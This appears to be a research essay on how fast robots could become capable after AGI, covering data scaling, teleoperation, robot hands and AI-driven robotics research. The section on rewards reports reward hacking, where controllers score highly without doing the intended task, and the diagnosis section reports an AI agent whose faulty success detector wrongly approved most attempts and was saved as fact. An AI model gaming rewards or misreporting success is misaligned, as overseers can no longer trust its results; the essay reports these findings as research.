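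Robots can improve predictably with more data, but slowly. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), a model's average score rose from 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations to 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million, as long as the tasks were sufficiently diverse. The shortfall from a perfect score of 1 followed a power law, with each tenfold increase in data reducing it by about a fifth. If that continued, halving the remaining shortfall would take roughly a thousand times as much data.

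High precision makes the demand for data grow even faster. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) tested three tasks, including putting a peg in a hole, and found that the logarithm of the data needed rises linearly with 1/(P − c), where P is the permitted error and c is a limit set by the system. In an invented example, c is 1 millimetre, and a robot needs 1,000 demonstrations to work within 3 millimetres and 10,000 to work within 2. The formula then implies that it would need a million to work within 1.5 millimetres, and that no amount of data would be enough below 1 millimetre.

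Generalist also found a power law in its 270,000 hours of data and declared that robotics was "no longer limited by data". The power law predicted the model's error in guessing the next movement, not its success at finishing a job, though more data also raised success rates on real robots. In April 2026, the company's next model averaged 99% on a set of simple tasks, such as folding boxes and packing phones, up from 64% for the earlier model. The dataset had roughly doubled. Under the power law for diverse demonstrations, that would not come close to cutting the failure rate from 36% to 1%, so most of the gain probably came from the company's other changes, which included learning from experience on each task. These are the company's own results, and it says that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

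### Learning from videos of people

People already do so many kinds of manual work that recording them may be the cheapest way to get varied data. But ordinary video leaves out much of what a robot needs. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he thinks it will be a long time before software can reliably recover precise finger movements from flat images. O'Shei notes that video also doesn't record touch or the forces at each joint. Companies have therefore started paying people to wear cameras, sometimes with sensors that track their hands.

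*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 20,854 hours of video, nearly all from cameras worn by people in homes, shops and workshops. Software estimated the positions of 21 points on each hand and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand. The model learned to predict these movements, then trained on up to 100 robot demonstrations of each test task. The tasks were difficult and included separating a single playing card from a deck and transferring liquid with a syringe. As the amount of human video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, average task completion, scored with partial credit, rose from 0.30 to 0.71 and showed no sign of levelling off.

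This is good evidence that video of people helps robots with fine finger work. It is less clear how far the trend will continue. Zheng and colleagues fit a formula to the model's prediction error, but it can't be used to extrapolate because, with the coefficients they print, the error would become negative after about 3,000 hours, which is impossible.

They also found that the robot needed little robot data. When they added about 50 hours of recordings of people and 4 hours of recordings of robots doing similar tabletop tasks, the robot could learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, with 88% success. Without either the large video collection or the matched recordings, it failed.

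Figure's test in unfamiliar homes, where training on human video raised success from 9% to 56%, also supports this. Figure says in *Introducing Index* that contributors upload 4.9 years of human work a day. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of video would take about 56 years. Figure also says it is "on a path to 100x", and a 100-fold increase in the upload rate would cut the time to about seven months.

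Developers disagree about how much robot data they still need. Physical Intelligence found that its model connected human movements with robot movements only after training on a large and diverse set of robot data. Generalist uses no robot data in its initial training, then adds about an hour of it for each task. Figure's *Project Go-Big* claims that a robot learned from human video alone, but it learned to navigate cluttered homes, not to handle objects.

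### Speed, mistakes and money

The need to act in real time helps explain why a robot would struggle to catch an egg, but not why robots can't assemble furniture, which can be done at any speed.

Another reason is that physical mistakes are harder to undo. An AI system that writes software can run a program a thousand times and discard the failures. But when a robot drops a glass, someone has to sweep up the pieces and set out another, so learning by trial and error is slow and expensive. Customers also demand greater reliability when failures do damage. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, which is tolerable in a warehouse where people can help. A care robot that lifted patients 20 times a day with 99% success would fail about once every five days.

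Low investment in the past also played a part. Chinese robotics start-ups attracted 50 billion yuan in deals by September 2025, two and a half times the previous year's total, according to Chen's *Take Ten-Thousand*. The robot maader Figure plans to spend over $1 billion on data and computing in a year. Datasets have grown so quickly since the money arrived that they must have been small partly because little had been spent on them. But developers had a good reason to invest in language first, since the text already existed.

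### What AGI would change

AGI could help robots most by improving how they learn. By definition it could do AI research, and Erdil's argument about the genome suggests that there is a more efficient way of learning to find. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, which includes whatever makes people such efficient learners and the instructions for the rest of the body. A robot that learned as efficiently as a person would need years of experience instead of 100,000 years, and developers could copy what it learned to every other robot. Nobody knows how long it would take to find such a method, and AGI might itself depend on methods that need huge amounts of data.

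AGI would also make it much cheaper to prepare recordings for training robots, which is desk work. An industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) estimates that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to record and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare. If AI did all the preparation for almost nothing, the total would fall from at least 600 yuan to little more than 100. Xiaomi (2026) already uses a vision-language model to label 100,000 hours of recordings because labeling them by hand was not feasible.

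Cheaper data and better learning methods make the 100,000-year gap a poor reason to expect capable robots to arrive decades after AGI. But robots would still need physical experience. To learn how hard to push a stiff connector, a robot has to push connectors, or a person has to do it while wearing force sensors, and each attempt takes as long as the connector takes to move. More robots could practise at once, so the delay would depend partly on how many there were and how varied their work was. Their mistakes would still cause damage, such as broken glasses. If a robot's sensors and joints were too imprecise for a task, better software could not fully make up for it, and someone would have to build a better robot.

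## Could an AGI do physical work with the robot bodies that exist?

If robots mainly lack intelligence, AGI would soon end most of the capability lag, because it could control machines that people already know how to build. If they lack good enough hands, joints and sensors, the lag would last until engineers had designed better ones. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that robots mainly lack intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who founded a company that has put tens of millions of cleaning robots in homes, thinks robot hands are still far from good enough.

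### Binder's argument

Binder's argument rests on three premises:

- Remote work includes operating machines, since people already fly drones, steer submersibles and perform surgery from a distance.
- An AI that can do all remote work has the skills it needs to learn to control almost any machine.
- Existing robot bodies, or ones that engineers could easily build, can do most physical work under competent control, as decades of teleoperation show.

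If all three are true, AGI could do most physical work as soon as manufacturers had built enough machines.

The premise about remote work is partly a matter of definition. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman shares Binder's view and counts robot control among the brain's tasks. He says economists who doubt that AGI would transform the economy are often imagining an AI that can't do many human jobs. Binder accepts that an AI that can do paperwork and programming but can't operate machines is possible in principle, but he thinks technology is unlikely to develop that way.

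Binder compares an AGI controlling a robot to a person operating an unfamiliar machine, who becomes passable within hours and proficient within months. He adds that even the hardest machines take people at most several thousand hours to master. But the comparison holds only if AGI learns about as efficiently as a person. An AI that needed huge amounts of data for each office job could be slow to learn a trade that had rarely been recorded.

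Self-driving cars give some reason for caution. Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, points out that they are taking much longer to learn to drive than teenagers do. Binder replies that these cars don't have human-level intelligence. He blames Waymo's slow expansion on the need to map each new city and write software for it, which a human driver wouldn't need. His reply is reasonable. Most remote jobs also involve constant learning, such as getting to know a new client's accounts, so an AI that needed thousands of examples of everything would probably fail at many of them. An AGI would therefore probably learn efficiently, but this isn't guaranteed.

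Even an AGI that learned quickly might think too slowly to control a hand. Binder replies that a model could run many times faster than a person thinks, or could leave the fine movements to a smaller, faster network, as Figure's robots already do. He also notes that a grasp takes only a second or two, so a fleet of robot arms could practise it a vast number of times. But when Anthropic put language models in charge of a robot model, it found that a capable language model doesn't always make up for a robot model that controls movement poorly.

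An AGI could therefore be excellent at paperwork but poor at fast motor control for some time. It could still do physical work where the robot can pause while the AGI thinks, such as fitting a socket, but it would struggle to catch a falling tool or steady a patient who stumbled. It could also try to design the controller it lacked, and how long the delay lasted would then depend on how fast AI could do robotics research.

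### What teleoperation shows about robot bodies

Teleoperation is the best available test of robot bodies because a person supplies the intelligence. If an operator can make a robot do a task, its body is good enough for that task. If the operator fails, the body or the controls could be at fault, so the body may be able to do more than teleoperation shows.

For light work, that minimum is already fairly high. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, as Binder notes, and have built underwater structures with remotely controlled submersibles. More recently, a remote operator used 1X's NEO humanoid to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry, though slowly and clumsily.

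*Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared teleoperating a robot with working by hand on ten household tasks, including folding a towel, pouring water and scooping rice with a spoon. People attempted each task 40 times with each method. Those working by hand succeeded in 397 of 400 attempts. Operators using the team's own interface, which pushes back against the controls when a learned model predicts failure, succeeded in 394 but took about 4 to 9 times as long as people working by hand. With an ordinary virtual-reality interface, operators succeeded in only 309 and took about 6 to 17 times as long.

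The robot maker Astribot reports much smaller delays in *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (2025). An expert teleoperating the robot took 10.8 seconds to pick up and place nine items on a table, compared with 8.4 seconds for someone working by hand. Sorting four items into two drawers took 41% longer by teleoperation. These are the company's own results on two easy tasks, but the robot had only simple two-finger grippers. A robot's body can work almost as fast as a person's, at least on tasks like these.

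Several other experiments suggest that the controls cause much of the slowness:

- In *DexDirect* (2026), people guided a robot's arm directly by hand. In the same amount of time, they completed 481 successful demonstrations, compared with 151 and 28 using two teleoperation interfaces.
- In *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (2026), 20 operators had a median time of 2.5 minutes with a touchscreen and 5.4 minutes with a joystick.
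- In *SwapBot* (2026), 12 operators generally worked faster and succeeded more often with the team's own interface than with a general teleoperation tool.
- In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), people moving an eye-surgery instrument took three times as long by teleoperation, even on their fourth attempt. The gap had been narrowing by about 27 seconds with each attempt.

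An AGI would avoid some of these problems. It could read the robot's joint positions directly instead of looking through a headset, and it could practise without getting tired. If it ran on the robot or nearby, it would avoid much of the transmission delay, which in Astribot's system is about a tenth of a second for images. It could probably do more with the same body than a human operator can, though nobody knows how much more.

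The *DexDirect* result is less encouraging than it looks, however. Someone pushing a robot arm can presumably feel when it meets resistance, so part of the improvement may come from the person's sense of touch. An AGI would have that information only if the robot had suitable sensors. Even with direct guidance, people typed successfully on a keyboard in only 71% of attempts.

There is also little evidence on heavy work. Binder says companies' teleoperation recordings contain few examples of robots using tools or exerting much force. He thinks this matters little in factories, where a tool can be bolted onto an arm and automatic screwdriving stations can already detect a crossed thread from the screw's resistance. But he acknowledges that a person usually still positions the parts and feeds them into these machines.

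### The jobs an industrial economy would need

Binder has also estimated how much of the work in an industrial economy needs a body. He started from the US government's input-output tables, which he also used to project robot production. He replaced the human labour in each industry with an equivalent quantity of chips and robots, then calculated the mix of industries that would let such an economy keep producing more of itself. That mix is mostly construction, machinery, electrical equipment, computers and other heavy industry, with few services and almost no consumer goods.

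He then used O*NET, the US government's database of the tasks in each occupation, to list the activities in the occupations this economy needs. He weighted each activity by the number of people who do it and sorted the activities by what a machine would need to take them over. Manual work is 33% of the total. The table splits it using his estimates that half of that category is factory work, 32% is field work and 18% is maintenance and repair.

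| Type of task | Share of the total | What would replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, or work no longer needed | Over half | AI without a body, or nothing |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | Sensors on the machine, with an AI sending the control signals |
| Inspecting, measuring and reading instruments | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a drone that carries them |
| Manual work in factories | About 16.5% | Robot arms and simple wheeled robots |
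| Manual work in the field, such as construction | About 10.5% | Mobile machines with arms, mostly not yet designed |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | About 6% | Robots with roughly human bodies |

His case is strongest for factories. Industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than human arms, but someone has to program every movement in advance. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped* explains that a factory usually has to present every part in the same place and orientation, which makes setting up a robot cost more than the robot itself. An AGI could look at each part and adjust the arm's movement. It could also deal with the rare part that arrived damaged or upside down, so the routine process wouldn't have to be perfect.

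Construction is less certain. Machines already dig, pour concrete and lift steel, while people join buried pipes, tie reinforcing bars and bolt hanging beams into place. Binder argues that this work is coarse and that machines already supply most of the force. He thinks nobody has built a general construction robot because no controller was good enough to run one. But he says a rigorous answer would require grading the tasks one by one, which he has not done, so his conclusion is an informed impression based on what the tasks look like.

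A separate scoring of 19,000 O*NET tasks gives some reason to doubt it. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, rated tasks on features such as how much unspoken know-how they require and how much data exists about them. Maintenance, agriculture and construction were the least exposed to AI. This supports Binder's view that repair is difficult, but makes construction look harder than he suggests. It doesn't directly contradict him, because the index reflects the strengths and weaknesses of AI and is weak evidence of whether a machine could physically do the work.

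Binder's view of repair is also a judgement. Much of the difficulty is in diagnosing the fault, which an AGI should be able to do, so he asks only whether a robot could reach the fault and fix it. He is fairly optimistic, mainly because of videos of remote-controlled humanoids. But the videos show household chores, with no power tools or digging, and he warns that they are a poor guide to reliability.

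The percentages probably understate physical work, because Binder weights an activity by how many people do it, not by how long they spend on it. Ten minutes of filling in forms can count as much as a morning of welding. In his industrial economy, about 47% of tasks are physical in some way, which is almost the same as Anthropic's estimate that physical tasks take up 46% of working hours in the whole United States. An economy made up mostly of construction and heavy industry should have a larger share of physical work than the country as a whole. The two studies define physical tasks differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

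More importantly, the analysis covers the jobs needed to build more machines but hardly mentions most of the physical services people buy, such as nursing, childcare, cooking and hairdressing. Robots could build factories without being able to bathe a frail person safely. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a 2026 update to his forecasts, Brooks says no robot can yet reliably help an elderly person get out of bed, wash or use the toilet, even if it only has to do one of these tasks. If Binder is right about industry, people could lose their advantage there but keep it for years in care work.

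### Brooks on touch

Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that human dexterity depends on a sense of touch that robots lack. He describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who has studied touch for decades. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes four times as long to light one.

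According to Brooks, the hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some receptors respond to gentle indentation, some to stretching of the skin, and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also contain sensors, which measure stretch and force. The Robot Report notes that people can do many manual tasks in the dark or blindfolded, so they can't be relying on sight alone.

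Brooks uses this to criticise companies that train robots on video. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from huge datasets, but they built on earlier work to capture and represent sound, pictures and text. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store and play back touch. He therefore thinks these companies are collecting the wrong data.

Brooks also says that nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. Most robots still grip with suction cups or with two parallel fingers, much like the robots he used at Stanford in the 1970s.

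AGI would weaken Brooks's objection about data much more than his objection about fingers. An AGI might learn to handle objects from far fewer examples, or collect its own touch data, but better reasoning wouldn't make a fragile finger last longer. Brooks predicts that dexterous robot hands won't be generally available before 2030, and he hopes they will be by 2040. He has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has had to answer investors who expect humanoids to replace those robots.

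Brooks cited Benjie Holson's 15 chores as examples of the dexterity that humanoids lack. Physical Intelligence's robots have since done most of them with only cameras and simple grippers. Evidently, many everyday tasks don't need anything like a human sense of touch, though better touch might have prevented some of the robots' many failures.

Sensors are improving too. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a hand from the Singapore company Sharpa with more than 1,000 touch sensors in each fingertip, roughly Brooks's figure for a person. Matching the number of sensors doesn't reproduce human touch, though, because a person's receptors detect several different things and skin repairs itself.

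### Numb fingers and metal hooks

Binder agrees that no robot hand matches a human one, but he doesn't think most work requires that much dexterity. People with anaesthetised fingertips grip too hard and fumble quick movements, but they can lift a brimming glass without spilling it. Some people with permanently numb hands learn to guide them by sight. Binder thinks you could do most tasks in mittens or with only two fingers, though slowly.

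Binder's best evidence is that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid metal fingers worked by a cable. A split hook is cruder than many robot grippers, so a good enough mind can evidently do skilled work with very simple hands.

But the hook's user still has a shoulder, usually an elbow, and a good sense of where both are, and can feel some of the force on the hook through the cable. The woman with the match had lost feeling only in her fingertips, and could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. These examples show that people can do without sensitive fingertips, but not that a machine could do the same work without the other senses that people keep.

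The examples also don't show how fast a robot would be. If robots took four times as long as people, an employer would need more than one robot to replace each worker, even if the robots ran 20 hours a day. Limited dexterity would then mean that more robots had to be built, which would lengthen the production lag.

Durability matters as much as speed, because a person's hands heal and can last a whole career. Suppose a $20,000 robot takes five times as long as a person. If it wears out after 2,000 hours, its body costs $10 an hour, or $50 for the work a person does in one hour. If it lasts 20,000 hours, that work costs $5. Neither brief demonstrations nor evidence from prostheses can distinguish between these cases.

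Binder also replies that workplaces can change to suit machines. A robot doesn't need fingers to hold a drill if the drill is part of its arm. Policy Gradients compares humanoids to the first electric motors in factories, which owners put where the steam engine had been. The large gains came later, when engineers rearranged the whole factory around machines with their own motors. Redesign is a convincing answer for new factories, but it takes time and money in existing ones and does little to help a robot do plumbing in people's homes.

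### Why are teleoperated robots so rare?

If robot bodies were already good enough, companies would probably be hiring people to control them remotely. Plenty of intelligent people would do the work for very low pay, perhaps as little as $1 an hour in the poorest countries. A company could in principle staff a warehouse in California with robots whose operators are thousands of miles away. Almost nobody does this, which suggests that robots lack something besides intelligence.

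Binder argues that remote control has been worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, such as inside a reactor or on the seabed. Elsewhere, it was easier to send a worker. This explains why remote control began in dangerous places, but not why large differences in wages haven't made it common since. It also creates a problem for his claim that nobody built general-purpose bodies for lack of anything clever enough to control them, because human operators were available all along.

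The slowness of teleoperation is a better explanation. Suppose a robot costs $3 an hour to own and run, its operator earns $1 an hour, and together they take six times as long as a local worker. Work that the local worker could finish in an hour would then cost $24. Even if the operator worked for free, it would cost $18, because the company would be paying for six hours of robot time.

Whether AGI could make the robot economical depends on why teleoperation is slow. If the cause is the controls, an AGI might do the same job in one and a half times as long as a person, and the robot's share of the cost would drop from $18 to $4.50. If the cause is weak or fragile hands, AGI would save little more than the operator's wage. The experiments with different interfaces on similar tasks suggest that the controls cause much of the slowness. So the rarity of teleoperation is good evidence that today's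 robots and interfaces together are not good enough for ordinary jobs, but only weak evidence that the bodies alone are inadequate.

Few robots have spent years doing varied manual work, so there is little evidence of how quickly their hands and joints wear out. Some people who expect AI to have enormous effects are also cautious about current robot bodies. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in an online discussion that he didn't mean to imply that human-level AGI could do human-level physical labour with existing robotics technology. He assumed that it would need cheap, human-like bodies, and that only a more capable AI could manage without them.

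### The tasks most likely to resist

Binder thinks automation will probably lag longest in work done by feel in places nobody can see, such as attaching a connector behind a flange or starting a bolt at the back of a cabinet. The worker's own hand blocks the view, so they rely on touch to find the hole and notice when a thread has crossed. Better reasoning helps little if the robot's fingers don't detect what is happening. Small cameras near the fingertips could make some of these jobs visible, but the tightest spaces may not have room for one.

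Routing cables is also difficult, because moving one end can shift the rest in ways that are hard to predict. Machines can already cut, strip and tape the wires for a car's wiring harness, the bundle that connects its electrical parts. But none can lay out a complete harness, and laboratory robots are only beginning to guide single wires into clamps. Fabric causes similar trouble. Policy Gradients reports that some attempts to automate sewing stiffen the cloth with chemicals so that robots can handle it like sheet metal.

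AGI would probably help more with cables than with work the robot can't see. A wiring harness lies in plain view on a bench, so much of the problem is predicting how the wires will move, which recent video models are getting better at. Low wages have also helped keep harness assembly manual, because hiring people cost factories less than developing machines for it.

Repairing old equipment combines several of these difficulties. The parts may be corroded or undocumented, and someone may have modified them decades ago. Policy Gradients gives the related examples of welding inside the cramped sections of a ship's hull and dismantling electric-car batteries whose designs vary between makers and model years. A robot may also need to push hard from an awkward position. Binder thinks force is the easier part, since a machine can clamp itself to something solid.

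There are ways to avoid much of this work. A technician, human or robotic, can pull out a failed unit and send it to a workshop, as airlines and data centres already do. Manufacturers can also ship whole rooms of electrical equipment already assembled, with guide pins and connectors designed for robots. These methods work best on equipment designed for them. When an old machine breaks, scrapping it may be cheaper than developing a robot that can mend it.

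Binder guesses that only a few percent of industrial tasks would be impossible to automate with current technology, and that a larger share would be possible but awkward. He expects engineers, with AGI's help, to improve the robots during the several years it would take to build enough of them, so he thinks poor robot bodies would add little delay. That may well be true for industrial growth, but the last few percent of tasks could still let people keep a physical advantage in particular trades for a long time. Houses often stay in use for a century, and many of those standing when AGI arrives would have wiring that nobody designed for a robot to reach.

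## How much could AI speed up robotics research?

AGI could do all the reading, designing, programming and analysis in research to improve robots' hands, sensors and control software, with as many copies working at once as there were chips to run them. But it would still have to wait for parts to arrive and for robots to finish their trials, so the speedup would depend on how much of the research is physical.

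### A simple model

Suppose that some piece of research would take T years without AGI, and that physical work, such as building and testing prototypes, takes up a share f of that time. AGI speeds up the physical work k times and everything else s times. The research then takes

T × (f/k + (1 − f)/s) years.

If research that would take 10 years without AGI (T = 10) is 30% physical work (f = 0.3), the physical work takes 3 years and the rest takes 7. If AGI makes the rest 10 times faster (s = 10) but doesn't speed up the physical work (k = 1), the 7 years shrink to 0.7 and the total is 3.7 years. If AGI also doubles the speed of the physical work (k = 2), the total is 2.2 years. With k = 1 and unlimited s, the research still takes 3 years. Computer scientists use the same formula, Amdahl's law, to work out how much extra processors can speed up a program.

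The table shows how long ten years of research would take for other values of f and k, with s = 10 throughout.

| Physical share of the time (f) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 0.3 | 3.7 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 0.6 | 6.4 years | 3.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 0.9 | 9.1 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

People disagree most about f, partly because it varies between problems. A new way of training an existing robot might need only a few afternoons of physical trials, while a new hand needs new parts. People who think robots mainly lack intelligence will expect a low f, while those who agree with Brooks about hands will expect a high one. The share can also fall when researchers replace a physical test with a reliable simulation, which moves that work from the slow part of the formula to the fast part.

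The value of k depends mostly on how many tests can run at once. Twenty robot arms can try twenty grips in the time one arm takes to try one. Better planning also raises k if researchers then need fewer tests. But parallel testing doesn't help when each test depends on the result of the one before.

AI could speed up robotics research by at least six routes, and each combines computer work with physical work.

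| Route | What computers can do alone | What needs a physical test |
|---|---|---|
| Better learning algorithms | Invent methods and compare them on existing recordings | Collect new data on touch and force; try the trained robot |
| More faithful simulators | Write the physics software and fit it to measurements | Measure friction, softness and wear |
| Generated training environments | Create scenes and tasks, and check that a robot could complete them | See whether the skills carry over |
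| Automatic reward design | Write and compare scoring rules | See whether the behaviour is safe and effective |
| Mechanical design | Draw parts and calculate loads and movements | Make, assemble and wear out the parts |
| Diagnosis of failures | Study recordings and propose repairs | Produce the failure and try the repair |

### Rewards and learning algorithms

Many robots learn by reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions and a program called a reward function scores the results. Engineers used to write these functions by hand, with much trial and error. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that write programs for robots, recounts how researchers began giving the job to language models in 2023. In one system, Eureka, a language model wrote 16 reward functions at a time, software trained a simulated robot with each one,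 and the model used the training statistics to write better ones. Eureka's functions outperformed those of human experts on 83% of tasks across 29 simulated environments.

But a controller can get a high score without doing what people wanted. BIRD, a 2026 comparison of reward-design methods, examined 67 controllers for simulated humanoids learning to walk or crawl. Nine scored more than 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. In another project, a reward meant to make a robot fold a chair encouraged the robot to unfold it.

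A reward that works in simulation can also fail completely on a real robot. A robot dog trained with a reward that Eureka had designed in simulation alone didn't walk at all. Its successor, DrEureka, added safety instructions to the language model's prompt. It also used the model to set how much friction and other physical properties varied during training, so that the controller would cope with a range of conditions. The real dog then walked at up to 1.83 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for a human-designed version. Both systems did their design work on computers, but only a physical test could show which controller worked.

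AI can also rewrite the training process. RoboCoach, an AI agent described by Li and colleagues, enlarged a robot's neural network in one run, added variety to its training images and fixed faulty code. On four real tasks in two laboratories, robots it trained succeeded 68% of the time on average, compared with 51% for reference versions prepared with similar budgets. However, code that runs without errors may still fail to train a robot. In another study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote training environments for three simulated tasks. The environments ran properly in 9 out of 10 attempts, but none produced a successful controller.

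Some progress may come from general AI research alone. In ASPIRE, a language model writes and repairs a robot's control program. Its success rate on a simulated nut-assembly task rose from 9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 98% with Opus 5, using the same robot, tools and test conditions. AGI would presumably bring similar improvements as soon as it arrived, at least for tasks that a simulator can represent.

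### Simulators and generated practice

Good simulators would lower f more than anything else. A simulated robot can practise thousands of times in parallel without damaging anything. For rigid objects and simple grippers, the results often carry over quite well to real robots. Li and colleagues describe ReSkill, which rebuilds a real scene in simulation from one teleoperated demonstration and develops a control program there. Over eight tasks, the programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. In a similar project, programs that had solved 10 tasks in simulation also solved 8 of them on the real robot.

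A small amount of physical data can sometimes correct a simulator. An AI agent in a project called SimEX builds its tools in simulation, then adjusts the simulator after a few real trials. It needed only about ten minutes of real robot time to learn tasks such as folding a towel. If most manual skills worked like this, f would be tiny for control software.

In other cases the computer evidence was badly wrong. A control scheme for robotic endoscopy looked sound when researchers replayed it against recorded data, but on the real equipment it completed none of 16 insertions, and every attempt ended in an emergency stop. An AI agent then improved the success rate from 2 in 21 attempts to 17 in 21 over four versions. The agent needed physical tests to do this, but not many, and people labelled the results for it.

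Hands are harder to simulate than legs or simple grippers, because the simulation has to capture how soft surfaces squash and slip. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents learn tasks on real robots and found problems that their simulations had missed, including bananas that squashed in the grip and gripper pads that wore through. They also had an agent teach a robot hand with 22 joints to type on a number pad. The hand proved hard to simulate accurately, but the agent learned entirely on the real one and was typing more than five keys a second within two and a half hours.

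AI can also create the scenes and tasks that robots practise on. The strongest result that Li and colleagues report comes from PyRUA-DataFarm, in which an AI agent rebuilds a task in simulation from a single recording of the real robot. The agent writes a program that performs the task, and a video model makes the simulated recordings look like photographs. Across five real two-armed tasks, robots trained on 100 of these artificial recordings succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, compared with 84 for robots trained on 100 teleoperated recordings. With an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured light, the figures were 87 and 46. Setting up a task cost an average of $21 in AI model fees, and each additional recording cost $0.80. At those prices, an AGI could produce practice material for a huge number of tasks, though someone would first have to record each one on a real robot.

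But generated environments often contain mistakes. In one project, AI agents built 25 simulations, and another agent that tried to break them found a real defect in about three-quarters. Human-made tests can mislead researchers too. An audit of seven established robot benchmarks found 22 bugs, and after the auditors' corrections, one system's success rate on a set of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%. AGI could do this checking much more thoroughly than people have, mostly without needing a robot.

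Simulators can also provide exact object positions and unlimited restarts, which reality doesn't. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 391 difficult simulated tasks under two sets of rules. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 77% when it knew every object's position and could restart without limit, and 30% when it had only the robot's sensors and usually couldn't restart. Restarts helped more than exact positions did. In a laboratory, someone has to put the objects back before each restart, so automating that chore could raise k considerably.

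### Mechanical design

There is much less evidence on whether AI can design better robot bodies, and Li and colleagues give the subject one paragraph. In an early project, a language model edited programs that described walkers made of masses and springs, and a simulator measured how far each one travelled. A later system, Debate2Create, trains a controller for every body it proposes, because a good body can perform badly with a poor controller.

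These methods search for bodies that move well. Robot hands also have to survive dust, impacts and millions of repeated movements, and a simulator can predict their durability only if somebody has measured how the materials behave. An AGI could still save a lot of time by comparing thousands of designs before anyone makes a part. It could also choose designs that are easier to simulate, such as those using materials and bearings with long records of use elsewhere.

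### Diagnosis by the AI that operates the robot

When a factory robot fails today, an engineer often has to reconstruct what happened. An AGI operating the robot could compare what it had intended with what its sensors recorded, then pass the lesson to every other copy. ASPIRE already does a simple version of this. It records each step of a program, with images from before and after. One robot kept failing because its target was within about 20 centimetres of a table edge, which triggered its collision-avoidance system. The AI used the record to identify the failed step and wrote a routine that tried several angles of approach.

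AI diagnoses problems better when it can run its own tests. In a study of simulated flying robots with arms, agents that wrote their own diagnostic tests, such as moving a camera to get a better view, succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 48% for agents that had only a record of the program's steps. Force sensing also helped in an experiment with a real arm. Programs that used force readings opened a drawer and turned a door handle in all ten attempts at each. Without those readings, programs from the same model opened the drawer four times and turned the handle once.

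AI systems are still poor at judging whether a robot has succeeded. On a benchmark of robot attempts, the best of 13 vision-based judges had a balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing would give 50%. Such mistakes can have lasting effects when an agent learns from its own conclusions. In the *SEAR* experiments, one agent built a faulty success detector that approved 699 later attempts and was wrong about 91% of them. The agent saved the detector's verdict as a fact and carried it into every later session.

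It is also easy to overestimate how much diagnosis helps. In one study, a small language model received advice after its robot program failed in simulation, and it recovered within five more tries in 85% of cases. It recovered in 86% of cases with advice meant for a different failure, and in 68% when it tried again without advice. An AGI would presumably make better use of the right advice, but the study is a reason to compare any claimed benefit of diagnosis with the results of retrying without it.

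Better reasoning could prevent many of the remaining failures without any change to the robot. Wang and colleagues examined 116 failed or partly failed trials in the physical part of *SEAR* and found none in which the scene was impossible for the robot. In 87 of them, the program had stopped at a limit, rule or motion that the agent had chosen, typically after one bad experience during practice. For example, one agent decided that the arm could reach only 0.49 metres, although tilting the gripper would have extended its reach to 0.56 metres.

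### People with AI, and AI on its own

AI can already help beginners program robots. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees who weren't roboticists formed two teams and tried to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. The team with access to Claude completed more tasks and took about half as long. But with only two teams, chance or a single skilled programmer could explain much of the difference.

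Anthropic later repeated the exercise with Claude Opus 4.7. Benzinga's *Anthropic Makes 'Fetch' Happen As New Claude Models Beat Human Teams* describes three trials in which a researcher mainly connected the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved commands. The model beat the earlier teams on much of the work, but it still couldn't get the robot dog to retrieve a ball under proper control. A researcher with more robotics experience could, so the robot's body was capable of it. Anthropic thinks current models would very probably succeed with more time and better supporting software.

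AI coding agents don't always help professionals. In a case study that Li and colleagues cite, four engineers who program industrial arms finished 14 of 21 tasks within the time limit without an agent, and only 4 of 21 with one. With the agent, they missed being able to watch the simulated robot move. The study was small, and a better connection between the agent and the simulator might have changed the result, but it shows that an AI that programs well won't necessarily be useful to robotics engineers.

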